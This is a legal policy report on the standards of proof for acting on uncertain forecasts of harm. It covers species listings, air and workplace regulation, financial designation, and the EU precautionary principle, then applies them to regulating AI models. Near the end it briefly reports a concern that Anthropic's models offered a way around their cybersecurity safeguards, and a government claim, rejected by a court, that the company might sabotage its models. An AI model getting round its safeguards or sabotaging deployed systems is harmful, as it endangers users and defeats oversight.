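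The forecast behind this decision was unusually specific. Biologists estimated that the beetle can't survive for long where the average summer maximum temperature is above 95°F (35°C). They projected temperatures for three thirty-year periods under moderate and high emissions scenarios. They expected every area of the Southern Plains, which made up 59% of the beetle's range, to pass that limit in the 2040–2069 period, and the beetle would probably die out there.

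The Center for Biological Diversity argued that an animal that might vanish from most of its range as early as 2040 was already in danger in 2020. In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Biological Diversity v. United States Fish and Wildlife Service* (2025), two of the three judges disagreed. Nothing in the Act, they held, requires officials to call a species endangered because of a threat that will arrive in about two decades at the earliest. They were reassured that the agency had already begun its next five-year review of the beetle. (The opinion quotes the 2024 wording of the rule on the foreseeable future and dates it to 2019, but nothing turned on this, since both sides accepted that the years 2040 to 2069 were foreseeable.)

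Judge Pan dissented in part. The agency had said that the beetle's condition in the two largest Southern Plains areas would become poor "by 2039", without giving a more exact date. She thought the evidence pointed to an earlier date, possibly in the 2020s. The majority answered that the forecast used thirty-year averages, that the beetle can survive an occasional hot year, and that neither side had suggested a more precise method.

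The figures lend her argument some support. In the Arkansas River area, which held 73% of the region's suitable habitat, the projected average for the 2020s was between 94.7°F and 95.6°F, depending on emissions. For the 2030s it was between 95.9°F and 96.4°F, above the survival limit in both scenarios. An official who averaged the same projections over ten years instead of thirty would have seen that area cross the limit up to a decade sooner, in perhaps ten years rather than about nineteen. The majority conceded that the agency would have been "hard-pressed" to call the beetle merely threatened if its predictions for the largest areas had been as bad as for the smallest one, where the beetle was already disappearing.

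The court nevertheless left the choice to the agency. The judges described the timing as a close call about uncertain data and said the Act leaves such calls to officials. They asked only whether thirty-year averages were reasonable, and said other choices might have been reasonable too.

The change of status immediately ended the ban on accidentally killing beetles by disturbing the soil in most of the Southern Plains, even though the forecast was worst in that region. The court never decided whether that made sense, because it held that the Center could not challenge the rules there. The Center's only witness photographed beetles on Block Island in Rhode Island, so the judges held that he wouldn't benefit from stronger rules in Oklahoma or Kansas.

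### When an agency uses uncertainty to refuse

Courts accept uncertain forecasts as grounds for listing. They sometimes also accept uncertainty as grounds for refusing to list, but the agency has to explain why its doubts support refusal.

In 2014 the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to list the Arctic grayling population of Montana's upper Missouri River basin, partly because it was unsure how this cold-water fish would respond to climate change. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reasoning in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Zinke* (2018). The agency had accepted that the streams were getting warmer and carrying less water, both of which harm grayling. The agency could not then cite uncertainty as a reason not to list the fish without explaining why the uncertainty favoured that result.

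The Pacific walrus raised a similar problem, made worse by the agency's change of mind. In 2011 the agency found that the walrus deserved protection but put off listing it because other species had higher priority. In 2017 it decided not to list the walrus at all. The Ninth Circuit sent that decision back in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Haaland* (2021) because the agency had not adequately explained what had changed since its earlier and much more detailed finding. The judges did not order a listing or say that the walrus was threatened, and a better explanation might have satisfied them.

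The same appeals court heard cases on the walrus and the bearded seal, which depend on the same sea ice. Officials listed the seal even though they said they did not know how large the effect would be, and cited similar uncertainty as their reason for not listing the walrus. The court upheld the seal decision because officials had explained their reasoning, and sent the walrus decision back because they had not. It did not rule on which conclusion was correct.

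### The right whale and the worst case

In *Maine Lobstermen's Association v. National Marine Fisheries Service* (2023), the D.C. Circuit considered whether the Act lets officials resolve doubt in a species' favour.

Only a few hundred North Atlantic right whales remain, and some die after becoming tangled in fishing rope. Under section 7, the Fisheries Service had to decide whether the federally regulated lobster fishery was likely to jeopardise the species. The data on how many whales the fishery harmed were poor. Where the agency was uncertain, it chose pessimistic assumptions about the whale, which it believed the law required. It relied on language in a 1979 congressional report about giving the species the benefit of the doubt.

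The court held that the agency had misread the law. A sentence in a committee's report isn't part of the statute, which requires officials to determine what is "likely" using the best available data, not to assume the worst. The judges also pointed out that mistakes in the whale's favour can harm people, since the restrictions could put lobster fishers out of business.

The decision was about consultation under section 7, not listing. But the listing provisions also use the word "likely" and require the best available data, so the reasoning easily applies to them.

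The lobster ruling makes it harder to read a precautionary principle into laws of this type. An official in the D.C. Circuit may not choose the 50% figure for the hypothetical newt just because a mistake in the other direction would be worse. That concern may be reasonable, but Congress would have to act on it, for instance by replacing "likely" with a lower threshold for irreversible harms.

The seal listing would probably pass this test, even though the Fisheries Service modelled only medium and high emissions. The agency's case didn't depend on the severe scenario, because it held even if warming stopped in 2050. A forecast is much stronger when its conclusion doesn't require harsh assumptions.

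### How much depended on deference

On scientific questions, these courts resolved most doubts in the agency's favor, and none of them decided that a forecast was correct. The Ninth Circuit called its review "highly deferential". In the beetle case, the D.C. Circuit said the agency's conclusion had to be sensible, but not necessarily the most reasonable one.

Under that standard, judges accepted considerable uncertainty about the speed and size of a harm and about exactly when the species would become endangered. They accepted rough models if officials disclosed the flaws and had other evidence. But in the cases that agencies won, the direction of change was never seriously disputed, and officials could explain step by step how the change would hurt the animal. Under the 2001 decision, an agency would have lost if it knew only that habitat was shrinking and could not explain why this mattered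 to the species.

Deference explains less about the cases that agencies lost. In the grayling and walrus cases, the agency did not give the court an adequate explanation to defer to. The lobster case depended on what the statute means, which judges decide for themselves, especially since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies on such questions in 2024. A precautionary assumption is therefore easier to challenge in court than an uncertain prediction, because a judge can treat the assumption as a mistake of law.

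Deference also limits how much these victories help supporters of early action. The bearded seal ruling allows an agency to act on a forecast reaching to the end of the century but doesn't require it to. If the Fisheries Service had studied the same models, explained carefully that it could not tell how the seals would cope without ice, and declined to list them, a court applying the same standard might well have upheld that decision. The beetle's defenders used the government's own forecast against it and lost because the court gave the agency the same deference that had protected the polar bear listing twelve years earlier.

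## How probable a harm must be under other laws

The lobster ruling left Congress free to set a threshold lower than "likely", and Congress has done so in several other statutes. Some of these statutes let an agency act on a harm that will probably never happen, though the agency may also have to show that the risk is large or that the remedy is worth its cost.

### Lead in gasoline and the meaning of "endanger"

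The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in annual steps. Nobody doubted that lead was poisonous in large doses, but people also took it in from food, water and old paint, and the agency could not show that exhaust fumes alone had made any particular person ill. The Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, sued along with other companies, arguing that the law required proof of actual harm.

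According to ELR's case summary, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the companies challenging the EPA's lead limits won before a panel of the court, but the full court withdrew that decision and reheard the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the full court upheld the limits by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that danger comes before injury. A town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm later turns away. The EPA could therefore act to prevent harm if it assessed the risk and found it significant.

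The majority also refused to require that a harm be probable. Officials had to consider probability and severity together, because either a small chance of a great harm or a large chance of a smaller one could endanger the public. But a catastrophe might be so improbable that officials could largely ignore it, and even a certain harm might be too trivial to justify national regulation.

The hypothetical newt fails the species test if its chance of endangerment is 47%, no matter how severe a harm its extinction would be. An official applying the *Ethyl* reasoning could act at 47%, or well below it, because that harm is so severe.

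Later evidence supported the EPA. Federal health surveys found that average blood lead levels in the United States fell by about 37% between 1976 and 1980, as the amount of lead in gasoline fell. Congress had already endorsed the court's approach in 1977, when it rewrote the Clean Air Act's main triggers for regulation to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health or welfare.

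### A danger now and an injury later

Other statutes use the word "imminent", which seems to rule out distant harms. Under section 7003 of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the government can sue over waste that may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment". Trilling (1981), a lawyer, examined whether that phrase covers potential harm. He counted 61 federal lawsuits under the Act by then, and 59 of them alleged such an endangerment.

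Courts have mostly applied "imminent" to the danger rather than the injury. In *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), the Supreme Court said that the threat must exist now, although people may not feel its effects until later. A leaking drum above a town's water supply qualifies even if the poison will take years to reach the wells, but waste that someone has already cleaned up does not. Writing "imminent" into a new statute might therefore exclude fewer long-range forecasts than lawmakers intend.

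*Reserve Mining Company v. EPA* (1975), one of the cases Trilling discussed, also concerned a danger that the court could not measure. The company was dumping mining waste that contained asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth, Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, could not find that the fibres would probably make anyone ill. It still found enough medical concern to order the company to stop, but because the harm was uncertain, it allowed reasonable time to do so instead of closing the plant immediately.

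### How large a risk counts as significant

The Supreme Court considered the size of the risk in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the *Benzene* case. Benzene is an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high doses. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It assumed that no dose of a carcinogen was safe, so it set the lowest level that industry could feasibly reach.

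OSHA had little evidence about how exposure at 10 parts per million affected workers. An industry witness estimated that the stricter limit would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. OSHA's cost estimate included about $266 million for equipment.

The Court struck down the limit. Justice Stevens wrote the plurality opinion, and three other Justices joined all or most of it. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote for a different reason. Stevens wrote that a "safe" workplace need not be "risk-free", and that OSHA had to find that workers faced "a significant risk of harm" before issuing a permanent standard.

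Stevens illustrated this by saying that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing gasoline vapours containing 2% benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left OSHA to decide where between them to draw the line.

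One in a thousand is far below "likely", but the plurality also required OSHA to show that it was more likely than not that a significant risk existed. An official who was 60% sure that a chemical kills one exposed worker in a thousand could therefore regulate it. A law that says only "likely" leaves it unclear whether it means the official's confidence in the evidence (here 60%) or the danger to a worker (here one in a thousand).

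Applying Stevens's *Benzene* figures to a single catastrophe also requires care. If a million workers each face a one in a thousand risk of death, about a thousand deaths would be expected, and some workers will almost certainly die. A one in a thousand chance of a disaster that kills a million people has the same expected toll, but 999 times out of 1,000 nobody dies. His figures describe risks to individuals, so they don't show that a legislature or court would accept the same odds for a disaster.

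The plurality gave OSHA some room for caution. The agency did not have to calculate an exact probability of harm, and it could use conservative assumptions about carcinogens if reputable scientists supported them, even at the risk of protecting workers too much. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit refused to allow a similar approach for the right whale. The two decisions concern different statutes, and the plurality required a finding of significant risk before it allowed any caution. Still, an agency's freedom to make precautionary assumptions depends on which law it applies.

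In 1987, after calculating the risk, OSHA adopted the same limit of 1 part per million. It estimated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers, nearly a hundred times the level Stevens had suggested might be significant. Having to measure the risk gave OSHA a much better justification, but workers remained under the old limit for seven years after the ruling.

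### One climate forecast and several legal answers

The amended Clean Air Act lets the EPA set standards for new cars if their emissions contribute to air pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Since 2003, officials and judges have applied this wording to climate change and reached opposite conclusions. They disagreed more about which questions the EPA had to answer before regulating than about the forecasts of harm.

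In 2003 the EPA refused to regulate greenhouse gases from cars. It said it lacked the power to do so, and that regulating would be unwise anyway because the science was still developing and other strategies were better. The Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). According to *Eliminating the Foundation* (Kranz, Jenks and Dewey, 2026), a legal analysis highly critical of the EPA's later position, the only scientific question the Court left the agency was whether greenhouse gases contribute to climate change. The EPA could decline to answer only for a reason connected to the statute, such as uncertainty so great that the agency could not form a reasoned judgment.

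In December 2009, the EPA found that six greenhouse gases endangered health and welfare. For this decision, known as the endangerment finding, it relied on changes scientists had already observed and on projections for the rest of the century. The finding became the basis for emission limits on vehicles, power plants and the oil and gas industry (*Rescission of the Endangerment Finding*, 2026).

Industry groups and several states complained that the EPA had not said how much warming would be dangerous or how likely it was. The D.C. Circuit upheld the finding in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012). It followed *Ethyl* and did not require the agency to set a numerical threshold. The court said the EPA had to decide only whether the pollution endangered people and whether vehicles contributed to it. The Supreme Court declined to review that part of the ruling.

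In August 2025, under a new administration, the EPA proposed to withdraw the finding, arguing in part that the science was too uncertain. It based that argument on a report by five outside scientists whom the Department of Energy had engaged. A federal court in Massachusetts later ruled that the group had broken the rules on open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program.

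The EPA's final repeal, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (February 2026), relies on what the statute means and how little the vehicle standards could achieve. The agency did not adopt the scientific argument. It now reads the law as covering pollution that does local or regional harm, and describes the path from exhaust pipes to climate damage as too uncertain and remote. It also thinks the older reading has no natural limit, since even water vapour could count as a dangerous pollutant.

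In 2009 the EPA first decided whether a danger existed and only later considered what the standards would cost. In 2026 it decided that it must consider the danger, the cost and the effectiveness of the standards together. According to Kranz and colleagues, American vehicles account for 7% of the global increase in emissions by 2100 in the EPA's modelling, along with 0.037°C of warming and 1.4 centimetres of sea-level rise. The EPA called those effects too small to matter and concluded that it could not make an endangerment finding.

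EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) fairly points out that the Supreme Court never reviewed the 2009 finding itself. But the Court did tell the agency to keep its scientific judgment separate from its views about whether regulation would be wise. It also rejected the idea that a step against a large problem is worthless merely because it is small. Kranz and colleagues argue persuasively that the new reading conflicts with both points, and the agency will need the courts to accept that later decisions have changed the law.

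The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. By then 24 states, a dozen cities and counties, health and environmental organisations, an electric vehicle association and 18 young people had challenged it in the D.C. Circuit. According to the Climate Litigation Database, some challengers asked the court in April to delay the main arguments until the EPA had dealt with four petitions to reconsider the repeal. *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process* (Chemnick, 2026) reported that environmental and health groups also sued in June over the agency's procedure.

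On 5 October the court refused the young people's request to suspend the repeal during the case (Lotshaw, 2026, *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding*). That refusal does not decide whether the repeal is lawful. The court also refused to put the litigation on hold, and it left a dispute about the evidence to the judges who will hear the main arguments.

### Whether a regulator must estimate the chance of failure

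Financial regulators face the same problem with rare events. After the 2008 crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place a large financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if "material financial distress" at the company "could pose a threat" to the country's financial stability, a much lower standard than "likely".

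When the council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, it asked what would happen to everyone else if MetLife were in severe trouble. It did not estimate how likely that was, because in its view Congress wanted it to prepare for a failure rather than predict one.

Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington cancelled the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016). The council's own 2012 guidance had listed factors for judging a company's vulnerability to distress, but the council dropped that inquiry without admitting the change. Collyer's ruling on this point therefore does not establish that every financial regulator must estimate the chance of a failure. The Fisheries Service had avoided the council's mistake with its longer forecast for the bearded seal.

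She also faulted the council for assuming large losses at other firms without projecting their size or how they would destabilise the market, and for refusing to consider what the designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) for the point about cost. In that case, the Supreme Court held that an agency deciding whether regulation is "appropriate" must consider its cost. The EPA cited the same decision when it repealed the endangerment finding, although the vehicle provision does not contain the word "appropriate".

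The missing probability matters because the council had estimated only part of the risk. Suppose a large insurer has a 1% chance of collapsing during the next decade, and a collapse would have a 60% chance of causing a wider crisis. The chance that the insurer collapses and causes a crisis is then 0.6%. Someone who reads only that a collapse would probably cause a crisis may greatly overestimate the danger.

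The council was also reasonably concerned that analysts may be bad at predicting the collapse of a company that looks healthy, and that a regulator could cause the collapse by publishing a high estimate that frightens lenders. Publishing a range for the whole industry would be safer, but less informative about any one firm.

The government dropped its appeal in January 2018. In 2019 the council adopted guidance that required it to estimate a company's likelihood of distress and to designate the company only if the expected benefits justified the costs. The council removed both requirements in 2023, under the next administration, although Congress had not changed the trigger. When a law uses a word as loose as "could", a change of leadership may affect the standard of evidence more than a change in the danger does.

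### The precautionary principle in Europe

The European Union's treaties base its environmental policy partly on the precautionary principle, which allows governments to act on a serious risk before the science is settled. European courts also apply it to public health. The courts have not read it as permission to ban anything that nobody has proved safe, although critics sometimes describe it that way.

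In December 1998 ministers from the member states, acting as the Council of the European Union, banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The ministers feared that resistant bacteria would spread from livestock to people and make related medicines useless. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition had advised that the evidence did not show an immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made virginiamycin, challenged the ban in court.

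The Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the ban in *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). It held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk, one based on conjecture without scientific support. They also may not demand zero risk, since no product could meet that standard. They need not wait for conclusive proof of harm, but the evidence available at the time must adequately support the existence of the risk.

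Under the court's ruling, independent experts assess the hazard and the probability of harm as well as the evidence permits, and elected or politically accountable institutions then decide how much risk society should accept. Ministers could reject the committee's conclusion only if they gave reasons based on evidence at least as scientifically serious as the committee's. In this case they relied on other evidence, including parts of the committee's report, and the court found that sufficient.

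The court also considered whether the ban was proportionate. A measure must suit its purpose and go no further than necessary, and its burdens must not be excessive compared with its aims. Farmers could raise animals without antibiotic growth promoters, and the regulation required a review of the ban by the end of 2000. The EU's general food law, adopted in 2002, makes similar duties explicit. When officials find possible harm but the science remains uncertain, they may take provisional measures, but these must be proportionate and officials must review them within a reasonable time.

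The duty to review partly makes up for the weak evidence required at the start, but only if officials are willing to lift a restriction when the evidence improves. The ban on virginiamycin never ended, and from 2006 the EU banned the remaining antibiotic growth promoters as well. That may have been good policy, but it gives companies some reason to doubt that a provisional ban will be temporary.

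### The arithmetic behind the thresholds

A simple calculation explains much of the difference between these laws. Let p be the probability of the harm, H the size of the harm in money, s the share of it that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure. Acting is worthwhile when

p × H × s > C

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand used a simpler version in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. He considered an owner careless for failing to take a precaution that cost less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss. This report's version adds s because regulation seldom prevents all of a harm.

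Suppose a disaster would do $100 billion of damage, and a $1 billion regulation would prevent half of it. The regulation pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above 2%, because its cost is 2% of the $50 billion in damage it would prevent.

A rule that officials may act only on "likely" harms would block the regulation if the disaster had a 40% chance of happening, even though the regulation would cost $1 billion and save an expected $20 billion. A "more likely than not" threshold matches the formula only when a measure costs half of what it could save, which is $25 billion in this example.

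The threshold also depends on how well the measure works. If the $1 billion regulation could prevent only 2% of the damage, or $2 billion, the disaster would need a probability above 50% to justify it. A cheap measure can also fail this test if it prevents very little damage. A reporting rule that costs $10 million and prevents 0.1% of the damage needs a probability above 10%, five times the threshold for the $1 billion regulation when it prevents half. The rule would need another justification, such as the information it gives officials.

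Each law uses different parts of the formula. The species law requires p to be "likely" for a listing and excludes C from the decision. Under *Ethyl*, the required p falls as H rises. The *Benzene* plurality required a minimum risk before OSHA could set a permanent standard. In 2009 the EPA considered p and H when it decided whether there was a danger, and left s and C for later. In 2026 it considered all four in that first decision.

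By this arithmetic, the EPA's argument that vehicle standards are futile is incomplete. A small share of an enormous harm can still be large, so the 7% figure alone doesn't show whether the standards are worth their cost. The agency says the repeal will save more than $1.3 trillion in vehicle costs. If the standards eliminated all the emissions behind the 7% figure, and damage rose in proportion to emissions, they would pay for themselves if the expected damage from the global increase exceeded about $19 trillion. Real standards would remove only some of those emissions, so the break-even figure would be higher. It would also depend on whether officials counted damage outside the United States.

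### What the formula leaves out

The formula gives the same weight to $100 billion of damage that a country can repair and $100 billion that it can't. Officials could assign a larger value to a permanent loss, but an extinct species or a collapsed society has no market price, so the answer would depend heavily on the value they chose. The formula also compares acting now with never acting, and omits the option of waiting for better evidence, which is more attractive if the harm can be undone.

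The probability may also be unknown. Suppose half the experts put the chance of the $100 billion disaster at 0.2% and the other half at 10%. The 2% threshold lies between these estimates. Their average is 5.1%, which favours regulation, but nearly all of it comes from the higher estimate. An official who uses the average has chosen to give both groups equal weight, and should say so. A court applying *Ethyl* or *Pfizer* might uphold that choice if real evidence supported the higher estimate. Under a statute that requires harm to be "likely", the weighting would make no difference, since even 10% is well below 50%.

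The formula also doesn't show who pays. The $1 billion cost might be spread across a whole industry or bankrupt a few hundred lobster fishers, while the people the regulation protects pay nothing. Without the regulation, a company might keep the profits from a dangerous product while strangers bear the risk. A measure that passes the test can still be unfair unless the government compensates those who lose. The formula is most useful for showing that always requiring harm to be "likely" will block many worthwhile precautions against very large harms. It is much less reliable for choosing the exact probability that should replace "likely".

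| Law and trigger | Probability | Timing | Severity | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endangered Species Act: "likely" to become endangered | More than 50% | Within the foreseeable future | Danger of extinction | The agency uses the best available data and need not quantify the decline |
| Clean Air Act, fuel additives (1970): "will endanger" | No fixed minimum; lower for graver harms | No fixed period | Harm to public health or welfare | The agency shows a significant risk, not actual harm |
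| Clean Air Act, vehicles (since 1977): "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" | No fixed minimum under the 2012 ruling | No fixed period | Harm to public health or welfare | The agency makes a scientific judgment; since 2026 the EPA says it must also weigh cost and effectiveness |
| Workplace safety law, as read in *Benzene*: "significant risk" | One in a thousand may be enough; one in a billion is not | In the benzene dispute, long-term exposure at work | Material damage to health | The agency shows that a significant risk more likely than not exists |
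| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act: "imminent and substantial endangerment" | The waste "may present" the danger | The threat exists now, though injury may come later | Substantial danger to health or the environment | The government proves the danger in court, not actual injury |
| Financial stability law: "could pose a threat" | No stated minimum; guidance on estimating the chance of distress has changed | No fixed period | Threat to national financial stability | The council justifies its finding; the 2016 ruling also required it to consider cost |
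| EU precautionary principle | No fixed minimum, but more than hypothetical | Before conclusive proof; provisional under the food law | Set by the level of protection that institutions choose | The authority shows adequate scientific support and a proportionate measure |

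## Who may act on a forecast, and how strictly courts check it

The United States government tried to ban the video app TikTok in 2020, and again in 2024 unless its Chinese owner sold it. Both times, officials feared what China might do with Americans' data. In 2020 President Trump acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets presidents restrict foreign transactions. Federal judges blocked the bans before they took effect because the law gives presidents no power over personal communications or the exchange of information. In 2024 Congress passed a statute that named TikTok, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025).

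The forecast was nearly the same in both attempts, but the legal authority differed. The president needed authority from an existing statute, while Congress could pass a new one, subject only to the Constitution. The same difference applies to any attempt to restrict AI models because of a forecast.

### How courts treat an agency's prediction

The Administrative Procedure Act tells courts to set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary, capricious, [or] an abuse of discretion". Judges applying this test look at the agency's reasoning and evidence, as they did with the seals, and give the most leeway to scientific predictions.

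The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its plant licensing boards to assume buried nuclear waste would never leak. No permanent burial site existed yet, and the Commission admitted that water might get into one after an earthquake, a meteor strike or careless digging. Its staff estimated that a large enough meteor would hit any given square kilometre once in 50 trillion years, but said nobody could rigorously verify such long-term risks.

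The Court upheld the assumption because it served a limited purpose and the Commission had deliberately overestimated other releases of radiation. The Commission was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". But the Commission had earned some of that deference by holding long hearings and publishing its doubts.

In *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court deferred to an agency's prediction that harm would not happen. An agency that studied a frontier model and forecast no disaster could therefore claim the same deference as one that forecast an epidemic.

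In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the Federal Communications Commission's decision to relax its limits on owning several newspapers and broadcasters in one market. The Commission had predicted that the change would probably not reduce ownership by women and minorities. Its data had serious gaps, but the Court accepted the prediction because the Commission had asked the public for better evidence and received little, and the law did not generally require it to commission its own studies.

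An agency could therefore act on imperfect tests of an AI model if it admitted their flaws. Its decision would be harder to defend than the Commission's, though, because the developer could submit its own tests, and an agency that ignored those would probably lose in court.

### Whether an old statute covers AI

Judges defer less to an agency's view of its own powers than to its forecasts. For forty years they generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now find the best reading themselves, although Congress can still write a statute that leaves a choice to the agency. The decision did not end deference on facts and forecasts.

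Suppose the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) wanted to require companies to get its approval before releasing a frontier model. Its statute lets it stop unfair business practices that are "likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", if consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury and the benefits don't outweigh it. A court might respect the FTC's forecast that criminals would use a model to attack hospitals. But the court would decide for itself whether selling a product that criminals might misuse is an unfair practice, and whether the power to stop unfair practices includes the power to license products.

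The FTC would also face the major questions doctrine, under which an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance needs clear permission from Congress. The Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to the EPA's plan to move electricity generation from coal to gas and renewable energy. Six Justices held that the EPA could not base such a plan on a little-used section of the Clean Air Act, noting that it had never used the section this way and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass similar programmes. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that Congress writes broad statutes so that agencies can deal with new problems.

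An FTC licensing system for AI would look much like the plan that failed. The FTC's statute dates from 1914, the agency has never used it to license a technology, the industry is enormous, and Congress has debated AI for years without creating such a system. Under *Ethyl*, the decision on leaded gasoline, an agency can show a lower probability of harm when the harm is more severe. But a graver forecast might hurt the FTC's case by making its decision more important, because the major questions doctrine requires clearer words from Congress for more important decisions.

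Narrower uses of old laws are much safer from legal challenge. The Food and Drug Administration can review AI software that diagnoses disease because it already reviews medical devices. The FTC can pursue a company that lies about its safety tests.

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* for regulating AI as a technology, from the research stage onward, instead of one use at a time. One of their reasons is that some capabilities surprise even the developers. Congress can't list dangers nobody has discovered, but it can still satisfy a doctrine that demands clarity, because the doctrine requires it to be clear about the power it grants. A statute could plainly let an agency suspend a model's release without naming every possible hazard.

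Passing an AI law may be difficult. After the November elections, Londono (2026) observed in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, that members of the new Congress wanted strict AI rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto.

### Powers the government has already used on AI

Meanwhile, officials have relied on laws about defence and trade. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on their largest models, including safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In February 2026 his Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models to the military without its usual restrictions.

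In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identified the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. The Act allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The word "may" sets a low threshold, but it isn't obvious that the feared harm met it. According to a summary by the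 law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

If officials relied on the 2018 Act to shut down the two frontier models, a court could do little to test their forecast. The Act exempts most decisions under it from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute. Officials might therefore have to justify the shutdown less fully than they would the listing of a species for protection.

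Courts have examined a different forecast about Anthropic much more closely. After the company refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". His department argued that it could not trust Anthropic not to tamper with its models. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 27 August that the designation violated the governing statute, was arbitrary, and punished the company for its public criticism.

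Lin found no "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its software. The government no longer disputed that the company had no access to its models once they were inside a national security system, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" AI. The government's conduct also contradicted its forecast. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before the designation, and his department was still negotiating a contract with the company immediately afterwards. Judges defer heavily to predictions about national security, but officials must act consistently with those predictions.

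In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin said the department was free to do, but it is weak evidence that the supplier will commit sabotage.

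The D.C. Circuit has been more sympathetic to the government. It is considering a second designation, which rests on a different procurement statute, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief. In April the court refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted its reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" while the military was in an active conflict. The judges were weighing the harm an interim order could do and had not decided whether the feared sabotage was plausible. When Lin ruled, that case was still pending and the government was expected to appeal her decision, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

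### How much proof a legislature needs

A legislature needs almost no proof to pass ordinary business regulation. The Supreme Court said in *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993) that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Congress could require AI companies to guard their models against theft without showing that anyone was likely to steal them. A state legislature could do the same unless federal law overrode it.

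Courts demand more evidence when a law restricts speech. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local television stations, predicting that many stations would otherwise fail. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court said the government had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural", and that the law would relieve them. It sent the case back for more fact-finding, then accepted Congress's prediction and upheld the law by five votes to four in 1997.

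California fared worse in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors. It relied on psychological studies and, citing *Turner*, asked the Court to defer to the legislature's prediction that the games would harm children. The Court refused and applied a stricter test because California was restricting games for their content, while the law in *Turner* applied regardless of what the stations broadcast. Under the stricter test, the state loses if the science is unsettled. The studies showed at most a small correlation with aggression, and the Court held that "ambiguous proof" was not enough.

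TikTok argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that China was unlikely to demand the company's data because it had better ways to spy on Americans. The Court answered that it owed "substantial deference to the predictive judgments of Congress". That phrase comes from the lead opinion in *Turner*. The TikTok opinion did not quote *Turner*'s warning about conjectural harms, which appears one page earlier. The Justices asked only whether it was reasonable to infer from substantial evidence that China might use the data, even if it had not yet done so.

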